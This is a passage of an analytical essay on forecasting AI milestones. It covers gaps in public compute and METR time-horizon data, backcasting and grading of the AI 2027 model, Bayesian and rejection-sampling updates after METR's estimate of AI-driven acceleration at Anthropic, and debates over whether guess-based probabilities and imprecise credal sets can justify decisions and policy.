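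Tadepalli gave half the weight to the price estimate and a sixth to each of the others, which produced the central growth rate of 0.92 and returns of 1.07. Equal weights would have produced a growth rate of 0.79 and returns of 0.92, which is below the threshold. The central answer still depends on a judgement about how to weight the four published estimates.

### Gaps in the public record

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines whether public data can support forecasts of this kind. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones but found that the records were too poorly connected. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems (27 closed and 35 open-weight), with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

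Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. METR had measured 26 of the 27 closed systems, but 19 of the 27 have no compute estimate, including every one from 2026.

The AI Futures Model relates the time horizon to effective compute, so the missing compute figures matter. A forecaster can fit a curve to the seven systems and apply it to the others, which assumes that companies' reasons for withholding compute figures are unrelated to how well their models use compute. A forecaster can also guess the missing figures from outside evidence. A third option is to plot the horizon against time, but this assumes that investment will keep growing alongside algorithmic improvements, as it has in the past.

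Of the audit's 71 quantitative observations, 52 (73%) come from one METR programme, a concentration equivalent to having fewer than two equally represented sources. A flaw in METR's tasks or scoring could affect all 52 at once, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will be too confident. The 73% figure describes the evidence for forecasts that rely on time horizons, not METR's share of all AI evaluation, because Costa chose systems with this kind of analysis in mind.

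A less obvious problem is that revising a benchmark can change the growth rate it measures. METR replaced the first version of its time-horizon suite with version 1.1 in January 2026. Costa compared seven systems measured on both and found that each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39.

The AI Futures Project switched to version 1.1 before its April update. Kokotajlo and Lifland then shortened their median doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. They cited the faster trend in the new version, results for new models and further analysis. Costa estimates that the new version alone would shorten a 5.5-month doubling time to 4.6 months.

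Whether this should change the forecast depends on why the two versions differ. Suppose the target is ten doublings away on the old scale, which takes 55 months. If the new version only stretches the scale, the target moves to about 12 doublings away, and the wait is still 55 months. Keeping the target at ten doublings would then shorten the forecast to 46 months, even though AI progress hasn't changed. If the new version corrects an error in the old one, the 46-month forecast is right. Seven systems are too few to tell which explanation is correct. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 systems measured on both versions.

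The test for stretching depends on the choice of scale. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 on a logit scale (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer), which means almost no stretching, but 1.31 on a percentage scale. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, so there may be no single correct conversion between the two tests.

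### What better measurements would require

Several of these problems have practical remedies, but most need the companies' cooperation.

| Unknown | Useful measurement | What companies would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | Computing power needed to reach fixed scores with successive leading models | Computing power per task, and the training behind each model |
| Present coding uplift | Experiments in which participants can't choose the tasks | Results for their own staff, and how much time staff spend coding |
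| Automated share of research | Success of each new model on the same list of research tasks | The task list, the weights and the ratings |
| Relation between horizon and compute | Both figures for the same systems | Training compute of closed models |
| Distribution of task lengths | Human times for projects lasting weeks or months | Anonymous records of how long internal projects take |
| Effect of a new benchmark version | Results for many systems on both versions | Continued access to older models |

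To get better estimates of uplift, METR is considering shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that participants will accept working without AI. It could also give everyone the same tasks. This would stop participants from withholding the tasks where AI helps most, but the assigned tasks might be less like real work. Assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would make refusals more common and the results less precise.

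A fixed list of tasks would also make OpenAI's success rates easier to interpret. If the company kept a sample of the tasks from March and gave it to each new model, a rise in success could not come from researchers delegating easier work. OpenAI would have to keep the solutions out of the training data and add harder tasks as models solved the old ones.

OpenAI said in September that companies should have to track their progress towards automated research publicly, though it also wants to protect security and proprietary information. Some of the most useful figures would reveal little sensitive information. Estimating Tadepalli's efficiency returns requires only growth rates, so a company could report that its models had become three times as efficient in a year without disclosing how much computing power any of them used.

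## Testing guesses against later events

Forecasters can also test a guess about a parameter that nobody can measure by comparing the model's output with real events. They can run the model backwards and compare the results with the past, or record a prediction and check it later.

### Running a model backwards

A backcast runs a model backward from the present to see whether it reproduces the known past. titotal ran one on the time-horizon model behind *AI 2027*, a check Lifland and Jurkovic had not done before publishing the model.

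The model contains a multiplier for how much AI speeds up AI research. It starts at about 1.1 and rises as AI approaches the superhuman coder. The multiplier falls when the model is run backwards, and titotal found that it implied research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times its 2024 speed. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools from 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. If those tools were the only difference between the two years, research in 2022 would have gone at no less than 1/1.3, or about 0.77, times its 2024 speed.

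Lifland and Jurkovic had set the present multiplier to 1.1 to match that estimate, but their formula also determined its past values. titotal calculated that if the multiplier was 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start of the forecast, it could reach only 1.17 by the time the superhuman coder arrived, so an AI that could do all of a company's coding would hardly speed up research.

Lifland and his co-authors traced the problem largely to the bug in the research speedup, which their program calculated from the wrong quantity. Let *x* be the fraction of the way from the present to the superhuman coder, with negative values for the past. With Lifland's multiplier of 8.5 at the milestone, the program used

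1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^*x*

when Lifland had meant to use

1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^*x*

At *x* = −0.3, the first formula gives 0.60 and the second gives 1.03. The second never falls below 1, so it can't imply that AI once slowed research down.

Lifland and his co-authors then compared the corrected formula with the average of six people's estimates of past multipliers, including Lifland's and Kokotajlo's. The two differed, but within the uncertainty of the estimates. Since the estimates are guesses too, this mainly shows that the model now matches its makers' beliefs about the past.

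Measured time horizons provide a more independent test. Before the correction, the model's superexponential curve fitted past horizons poorly and its exponential curve fitted them fairly well. Afterwards, the superexponential curve fitted much better, while the exponential curve fitted the three earliest points less well. Lifland and his co-authors called the good fit partly luck and said that a backcast before publication would have revealed the bug.

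They still don't think backcasts should be decisive. The record of time horizons is a single noisy trend that combines three sets of tasks with different properties. They give less weight to the oldest models, and find it implausible that GPT-3 had an 80% horizon of 2 seconds, which they think should have been essentially zero. titotal asked why GPT-3's 2 seconds should be meaningless if GPT-3.5's 8 seconds is not, and noted that leaving out the oldest points made a published graph look better.

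The oldest measurements may well be unreliable, but a forecaster should decide which points to trust before seeing which ones the model fits. Passing a backcast is weaker evidence than failing one, because curves that are similar over the past can differ enormously by 2030. Backcasts are therefore most useful for ruling values out. For the AI Futures Model, for instance, Lifland rejected a ratio of 0.7 between the effective compute needed for successive doublings, partly because the model reproduced the past poorly with that value.

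### Grading *AI 2027*

A prediction made in advance is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the model to fit the answer. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. They gave each quantity a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted.

For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June, about two months later, but OpenAI took until October, about six months. Its valuation therefore rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace.

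Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction and found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Different ways of averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator.

The results varied widely between quantities. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The forecasters graded coding uplift as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting value.

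The grade for time horizons depended on which curve counted as the prediction. Horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that had been adjusted to the scenario's speed. They grew only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had publicised, which was produced by separate code that contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo later added a note estimating the overall pace at about 75%, based on data up to July 2026. In August the group gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics were used and how they were averaged. By then it had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so some of the increase may be due to the choice of metrics rather than faster progress.

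Stretching the scenario's timeline to match the actual pace of progress gives a new forecast. In the scenario, the period in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence begins in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of the period from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adjusting for the slower growth in computing power and staff that Lifland and Kokotajlo expected gave a period from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

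This method assumes that quantities people can already observe are a good guide to the later stages. One critic objected that the 65% mostly reflected quantities such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while coding uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight in August, when a pace of 75% moved his forecast for the automated coder only one month earlier.

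### Forecasters who were too slow

*AI 2027* was an aggressive forecast, but most others were too conservative. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). He also graded his own forecasts, including some he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

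| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
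| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd rated *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

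Todd gave two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. The fast trend continued, so those numbers were wrong. He had also underestimated how quickly scores rise on a steady logarithmic trend, where going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%.

These misses are correlated, because mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all rise when AI improves faster than expected. Six errors in the same direction may therefore amount to only one or two separate mistakes. Most of the forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by this point.

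Scoring a forecast's outcome rarely shows which guess was wrong. Scoring a parameter directly is more informative, as Ryan Greenblatt did in a post for Redwood Research. He had expected AI's 50% time horizon to be about 4 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. It turned out to be about 20 times as long, and he considered more than 100 times plausible.

Checking a forecast's inputs can also reveal errors long before the predicted date. Davidson's takeoff model, also called the Full Takeoff Model, had a median of about 2040 for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy profoundly. According to Lifland and his co-authors, some of its key parameters were far off, and correcting them moves the median to around 2030.

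### Updating a parameter

Bayes' rule determines how much a new observation should change a guess. The forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each possible value by the likelihood, which is how probable the observation would be if that value were correct. The forecaster then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, a forecaster thinks the gain from AI coding help (uplift minus one) doubles every 3.5, 5 or 8 months, and considers the three equally likely. Over the next three months, the measured gain grows 1.8-fold. The measurement has an error of 0.2 on the natural logarithm, or roughly 20% either way.

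A doubling time *d* predicts growth of 2^(3/*d*) in three months. If the errors follow a bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to

exp(−½ × [(ln 1.8 − ln 2^(3/*d*))/0.2]²)

| Doubling time | Prior | Predicted growth | Relative likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 33% | 1.81-fold | 1.00 | 51% |
| 5 months | 33% | 1.52-fold | 0.69 | 35% |
| 8 months | 33% | 1.30-fold | 0.26 | 13% |

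The observation almost exactly matches the shortest doubling time, yet that value gets only about half the probability. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the average wait for an automated coder falls from 23 months to 20.

The probabilities depend heavily on the size of the error, which forecasters often have to guess too. If the error were 0.1, the probabilities would be 81%, 19% and less than 1%. If it were 0.4, they would be 38%, 35% and 27%, which is hardly different from the prior.

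Bayes' rule also can't give any probability to a value that the forecaster left out of the prior. If the true doubling time were 2 months, more data would push the probability towards 3.5 months and never below it. This is one reason to give priors wide ranges.

The AI Futures Project has mostly revised its parameters by judgement. The table shows how Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have changed. The first row is for the superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the automated coder in the other rows.

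| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule can't expect in advance to revise a forecast in a particular direction, because the forecast should already include any foreseeable change. Both forecasters moved their predicted dates later and then earlier again, as one would hope. But the group's next revision, in November 2026, was much larger than the previous two and in the same direction.

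### METR's estimate at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the review for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

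METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement was an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

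The last column of the table multiplies the extra speed by that 80%. For example, an acceleration of 1.9 becomes 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7.

| Analysis | Acceleration | Part due to AI, at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.7 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |

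Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

An acceleration of 1.7 in overall progress requires a much larger speedup of researchers, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the case where AI doubles the overall pace:

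1. If only algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra used 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration came from AI.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speedup of labour has to be the square of the speedup of algorithms, or about 4 to 9.
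3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour. This raises the required uplift to perhaps 10.

Kwa's growth rates are 2.6-fold a year for computing power and 5-fold a year for software. They give 2.6 in the first step, which is within Cotra's range. The second step depends on a simple formula whose exponents nobody has measured well. Cotra called the final figure very uncertain, but noted that it was close to the 12-fold uplift Anthropic staff had informally reported.

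### Keeping the runs that match

Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had published distributions from the AI Futures Model, and even the most aggressive, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 in November 2026. They estimated that the research speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule, although in August they had judged overall progress to be behind it.

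They kept the model and its parameter distributions, but rejected every Monte Carlo run in which AI's speedup of progress in November 2026 was not close to 1.7. They based the new forecast on the remaining runs, a method called rejection sampling.

This method applies Bayes' rule without a likelihood formula. It keeps a combination of parameters more often if that combination produces the observed result more often, so the kept values follow the updated distribution. In the invented example, a program could draw each doubling time 1,000 times and keep each draw with a probability equal to its relative likelihood. It would keep about 1,000, 691 and 261 draws, which again gives 51%, 35% and 13%.

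Filtering on the 1.7-fold speedup gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, only three months after the forecast. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than anyone else in the group, had given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues then added a second condition, that AI's contribution had been a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, and the forecast moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months takes the gain from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling it about every 3.3 months. Many runs that matched only the November figure had been lower in May and risen faster. A run that went from 1.1 to 1.7, for example, would have doubled its gain about every 2.1 months. The second condition removes such runs, and the remaining runs are growing more slowly when the forecast begins.

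They also used several simpler methods, most of which gave later dates than the filtered model.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on November only | February 2027 |
| Extending recent progress in research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
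| Extending Anthropic's figures on automation of its research | Late 2027 |
| Extending self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives an earlier date than the research-taste method partly because it includes further speedups from automation. The runs left after filtering also usually start with better research taste. In the median run, AI was already as good as a median human researcher by September 2026.

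The forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

### Explaining the miss

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the miss in both the parameters and the equations. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of the leading causes they proposed was how the model treats coding by AI that is close to the automated-coder milestone.

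Filtering can fix faulty parameter values but not faulty equations. If some parameter values were too pessimistic, the surviving runs should have better ones. But if an equation was wrong, every surviving run contains the same mistake, and the filter may select strange parameter values that compensate for it. Those runs would match November 2026 but could still be badly wrong about 2027.

A surprising observation also leaves few runs to work with. If fewer than 4% of 10,000 runs reach 1.7, fewer than 400 remain, and fewer still are close to 1.7. These runs come from the tails of the parameter distributions, and the shape of those tails often reflects the choice of a lognormal more than anyone's considered opinion.

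The other possible explanation is that the 1.7 is too high. It combines a noisy measurement with a guess that 80% of the acceleration came from AI. In the analysis with all developers, the same 80% gives 1.3, which would have been much less surprising. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it remained considerably uncertain.

Suppose, to simplify, that a model gives a 60% chance of a 1.2-fold speedup, 36% of 1.4 and 4% of 1.7. Keeping only the runs that match 1.7 raises the probability of 1.7 to 100%. But METR's range of 1.3 to 3, if treated as an 80% interval, corresponds to a logarithmic error of about 0.33. Applying Bayes' rule with that error gives probabilities of 50%, 44% and 6%. The forecast changes little because the measurement is too uncertain to outweigh a prior of 4%.

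That calculation relies too heavily on the model. Because the equations could be wrong, a forecaster should give a result in the tail a probability of more than 4%. There was other evidence for a large speedup, including the reports from Anthropic's staff. Cotra notes that Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. A large revision was therefore reasonable, but the specific median of February 2027 depends on treating one uncertain estimate as exact.

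Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting to the exact points on one graph. He also thought much of their revision should have come months earlier, when the companies were already describing how fast they were moving.

The new forecast can be tested unusually soon. If AI's contribution keeps growing as it did between May and November, the speedup should reach about 2.3 by February 2027. If a second assessment at Anthropic found a speedup near 1.7, that would be a reason to move the forecast later again.

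## Whether to use numbers that rest on guesses

Many inputs to AI forecasts will remain guesses for now, but people still have to make decisions that depend on them. Suppose a government can buy a precaution for $10 billion that prevents $40 billion of damage if some AI milestone arrives within five years, and does nothing otherwise. If the probability that the milestone arrives in that time is *p*, the precaution prevents $40 billion × *p* of damage on average, so it is worth buying when *p* is above 25%.

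The government needs to know only whether *p* is above or below 25%. People disagree about whether forecasts that rest on guesses can establish even that, and about what to do if they can't.

### The case for a flawed model

When Lifland and his co-authors defended the *AI 2027* model, they argued that nobody can avoid taking a view on timelines. Law school, for example, costs a lot now and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, while one who avoids all costly commitments is in effect assuming that it could be close. A student who estimates a 10% chance of AGI before graduation, and enrols anyway, has at least made the assumption explicit.

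They think the realistic alternative to a model is intuition alone, and that intuition plus a model is better. Lifland starts from explicit models and then adjusts the results by judgement. He is content with a purely intuitive number when a decision is minor or hard to break into parts.

Explicit numbers also give critics something to correct. Kokotajlo found that the median estimate in a forecast by Ted Sanders for the computing power needed to run transformative AI was 8 to 10 orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. He thought this was far too high, and the two had a productive exchange about it. An argument without numbers that AGI is far off would have hidden the disagreement.

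One objection is that a model with so many adjustable inputs only reflects its makers' intuitions. Lifland agreed that the number of inputs was a reason to distrust the model. But Kokotajlo, one of its makers, moved his own median later, to 2028, in significant part because of it.

A formal model can still be worse than none. Paul Samuelson's economics textbook predicted for years that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. In the 2010s, European politicians defended spending cuts with a paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, whose key average left out five of twenty countries because of a spreadsheet error. In both cases, people trusted the numbers more than they should have. A model improves on intuition only if people give it appropriate weight. That is easier for Lifland, who knows which inputs are guesses, than for the nearly one million people who visited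 the *AI 2027* website in its first weeks.

### The case for demanding better support

titotal, a computational physicist, wants a model to have strong conceptual justification or a successful test against data before anyone makes decisions based on it. In titotal's view, the *AI 2027* model had neither. titotal doesn't mind rough models as an intellectual exercise, but objects to presenting them as rigorous research, and most of all to people basing life decisions on them. titotal offered no rival forecast, because precise dates would only make people more overconfident. The advice was to look for plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if the forecast turned out to be wrong.

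This standard makes most sense for decisions that people can't undo. Somebody who spends their retirement savings because they expect AGI in 2027 can't get the money back if the forecast is wrong.

Lifland and his co-authors agreed with the advice about plans but thought it was hard to apply without probabilities. If extreme uncertainty means that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of AGI within five years is 0.5%, and a precaution that is worthwhile only if that chance is above 25% is not justified. If it means giving some weight to the views of executives and researchers at AI companies, who often expect AGI soon, the chance is much higher. Deciding which futures a plan should cover depends partly on judging how likely they are.

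Doing nothing can backfire too. Someone working in AI governance replied to titotal with examples of the life decisions in question: moving into AI safety work, saving more, and putting off a PhD or having children. They called these reasonable hedges that do no irreversible damage if AGI comes late. That is true of most of them, although people who delay having children can't always have them later.

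According to the same reply, some decisions have no good compromise. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might work with the current administration immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A plan halfway between these could do poorly in either case, so even rough evidence about when AGI will arrive is valuable.

titotal's standard is a good one for trusting a particular date, but too strict as a condition for using a model at all. No model of AI timelines meets it, including the unstated one behind carrying on as usual. Another commenter suggested using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving *AI 2027* very little weight among them. This would respect most of titotal's criticisms and still produce a probability.

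### Whether guesses can justify public policy

Unlike a private person, who can act on a hunch, a government has to justify its decisions to the people it restricts. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* on this duty. They accept forecasting as research or as a help to companies. They worry about policies, such as restricting the release of open AI models, that would burden people who could reasonably reject a guess as the reason. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways.

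Inductive estimates use past cases. For example, an insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. There is no such record for human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed comparisons with extinct animals and the industrial revolution, but neither is evidence about whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Deductive estimates use a reliable theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can calculate how often very large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

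Subjective estimates, which are the forecaster's own judgement, vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Even after months of discussion, the estimates of the 75th-percentile expert and the 25th-percentile superforecaster differed by at least a factor of 100.

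We can't use track records to decide which of these forecasters to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard logarithmic score, it would take about 100 million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better. That calculation assumes the two answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, but nobody has a record that long either.

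The argument is weaker for forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

| Basis for the estimate | Extinction caused by AI | AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | No close precedent | Years of benchmark scores and time horizons, but no past example of an automated coder |
| Theory | None | Formulas such as Amdahl's law, with guesses among their inputs |
| Judgement | Impossible to score | Possible to score on near-term milestones |

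Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They call forecasts of AI milestones more achievable and more meaningful, because a forecaster who has predicted several milestones well will probably do well on others. The problem with rare events mostly disappears, since many milestones have a substantial chance of arriving within a few years. Their criticism of weak theory still applies, and one of their examples, the assumption that AGI needs about as much computation as a brain, comes from forecasts of capability.

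Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that a milestone precise enough to score may not matter much. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy. The automated coder would matter a great deal, but it is hard to score because its definition depends on what a company would choose in a hypothetical situation.

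Whether their point about justification applies depends on the policy rather than on the type of forecast. A government can fund better measurements of AI without restricting anyone, so a rough forecast may be enough to justify the funding. A ban needs much better evidence, whether it is based on a probability of extinction or a predicted date for the automated coder.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also wanted policies that help if the risk is high. I would add that requiring a policy to help even when the risk is negligible rules out anything that works like insurance.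 The $10 billion precaution does nothing unless the milestone arrives, so it would fail this test even if the milestone were very likely.

### When even the median is a guess

Forecasters usually express ignorance by widening a distribution, but even a very wide single distribution gives one exact probability for any event. Suppose the wait for the milestone has a lognormal distribution with a median of 10 years and an 80% interval from 2.8 to 36 years. The chance that it arrives within five years is 24%, so the government shouldn't buy the precaution. If the median were 9.5 years, with the same relative spread, the chance would be 26% and the government should buy it. The decision then depends on a half-year difference in the median, which nobody can judge by intuition.

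Defenders of imprecise probability would instead use a set of distributions, called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule when new evidence arrives. If the members' medians range from 3.9 to 26 years, and each distribution has the same relative spread as before, their probabilities for the next five years range from 5% to 60%.

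A range like this can describe preferences that no single probability can. Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests the opposite. Their choices make sense if they dislike unknown odds, because the chance of red is exactly 1/3 while the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

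In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) defends credal sets on the grounds that choosing one distribution is often arbitrary. He made the same point to the developers of the AI Futures Model. If a forecaster is considering medians of 40 and 50 and has no reason to prefer either, DiGiovanni would keep both and everything in between.

A critic replied that this amounts to rejecting medians for any unprecedented event, even though forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. DiGiovanni answered that the range should widen gradually as events become less familiar. The range can still exclude some values, and he thought a median of 2060 for AGI was unreasonable given the pace of progress. He thought forecasters' successes elsewhere justify some precision, but that it is unclear how much carries over to AGI.

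His answer meets the objection, since a credal set can still give a good deal of information about an unprecedented event. Some imprecision is also hard to avoid. In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847, which most people would find silly. It is harder to decide how wide the range should be. A forecaster who gives a very wide range is rarely wrong but learns little from the outcome.

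Averaging the members of the set gives a single number, but that number depends on the weights. Equal weight on every probability from 5% to 60% gives an average of 32.5%, while equal weight on every median from 3.9 to 26 years gives 19%. The government should buy the precaution at the first average but not at the second. The principle of indifference has the same difficulty with doubling times.

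The ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary too. DiGiovanni accepts this but argues that a set is still less arbitrary than a single distribution. That seems right when the ends are far from 25%, because widening 5–60% to 4–65% doesn't change the decision. But a range starting at 24% leads to a different decision from one starting at 26%, so decisions based on a credal set can also depend on tiny differences.

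### Decision rules for a set

The usual rule for a single distribution is to choose the option with the best expected result. A set of distributions gives each option a range of expected results, so choosing between options requires a further rule. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several such rules.

One decision rule for imprecise probabilities is maximality. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* defines it as a rule under which a person prefers one option to another only if the first has a higher expected value under every probability distribution in their set. An option is permissible if no alternative is preferred to it.

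Under maximin, the government would find each option's expected result under the member of the set least favourable to that option, then choose the option with the best such result. The table applies both rules to the precaution, assuming that the milestone causes exactly $40 billion of damage if the government doesn't take it.

| Probability of the milestone | Expected cost with the precaution | Expected cost without it | Unanimity | Maximin |
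|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–60% | $10 billion | $12–24 billion | Buy | Buy |
| 5–60% | $10 billion | $2–24 billion | Either is permissible | Buy |
| 5–20% | $10 billion | $2–8 billion | Don't buy | Don't buy |

Even a range as wide as 30–60% is enough to make the decision. Under the unanimity rule, a range of 5–60% leaves it undecided, because the expected net benefit then runs from a loss of $8 billion to a gain of $14 billion.

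The government is undecided, but it doesn't consider the two options equally good. If it did, a small discount would settle the choice. But cutting the price from $10 billion to $9 billion only lowers the threshold from 25% to 22.5%, which is still inside the range. More research may not help much either. Raising the bottom of the range from 5% to 15% would be real progress, but the government would still be undecided.

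Maximin does give an answer for 5–60%, but that answer doesn't depend on most of the set. In this example, maximin means buying the precaution whenever the top of the range is above 25%, so a single pessimistic member of the set can determine the decision.

Critics usually object that unanimity permits too much. DiGiovanni replies that people can choose between the permissible options for other reasons. A government might consider who would pay for a precaution, or whether the precaution could be cancelled later. The rule also gives clear answers to everyday questions, such as whether to use the pavement or wander blindly in the road, because no sensible distribution makes the road safer.

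Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argued that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. Suppose somebody will be offered two bets on the same event, one after the other. The first wins $15 if the event doesn't happen and loses $10 if it does. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at some probabilities between 10% and 80%, so a person with that range for the event may refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5.

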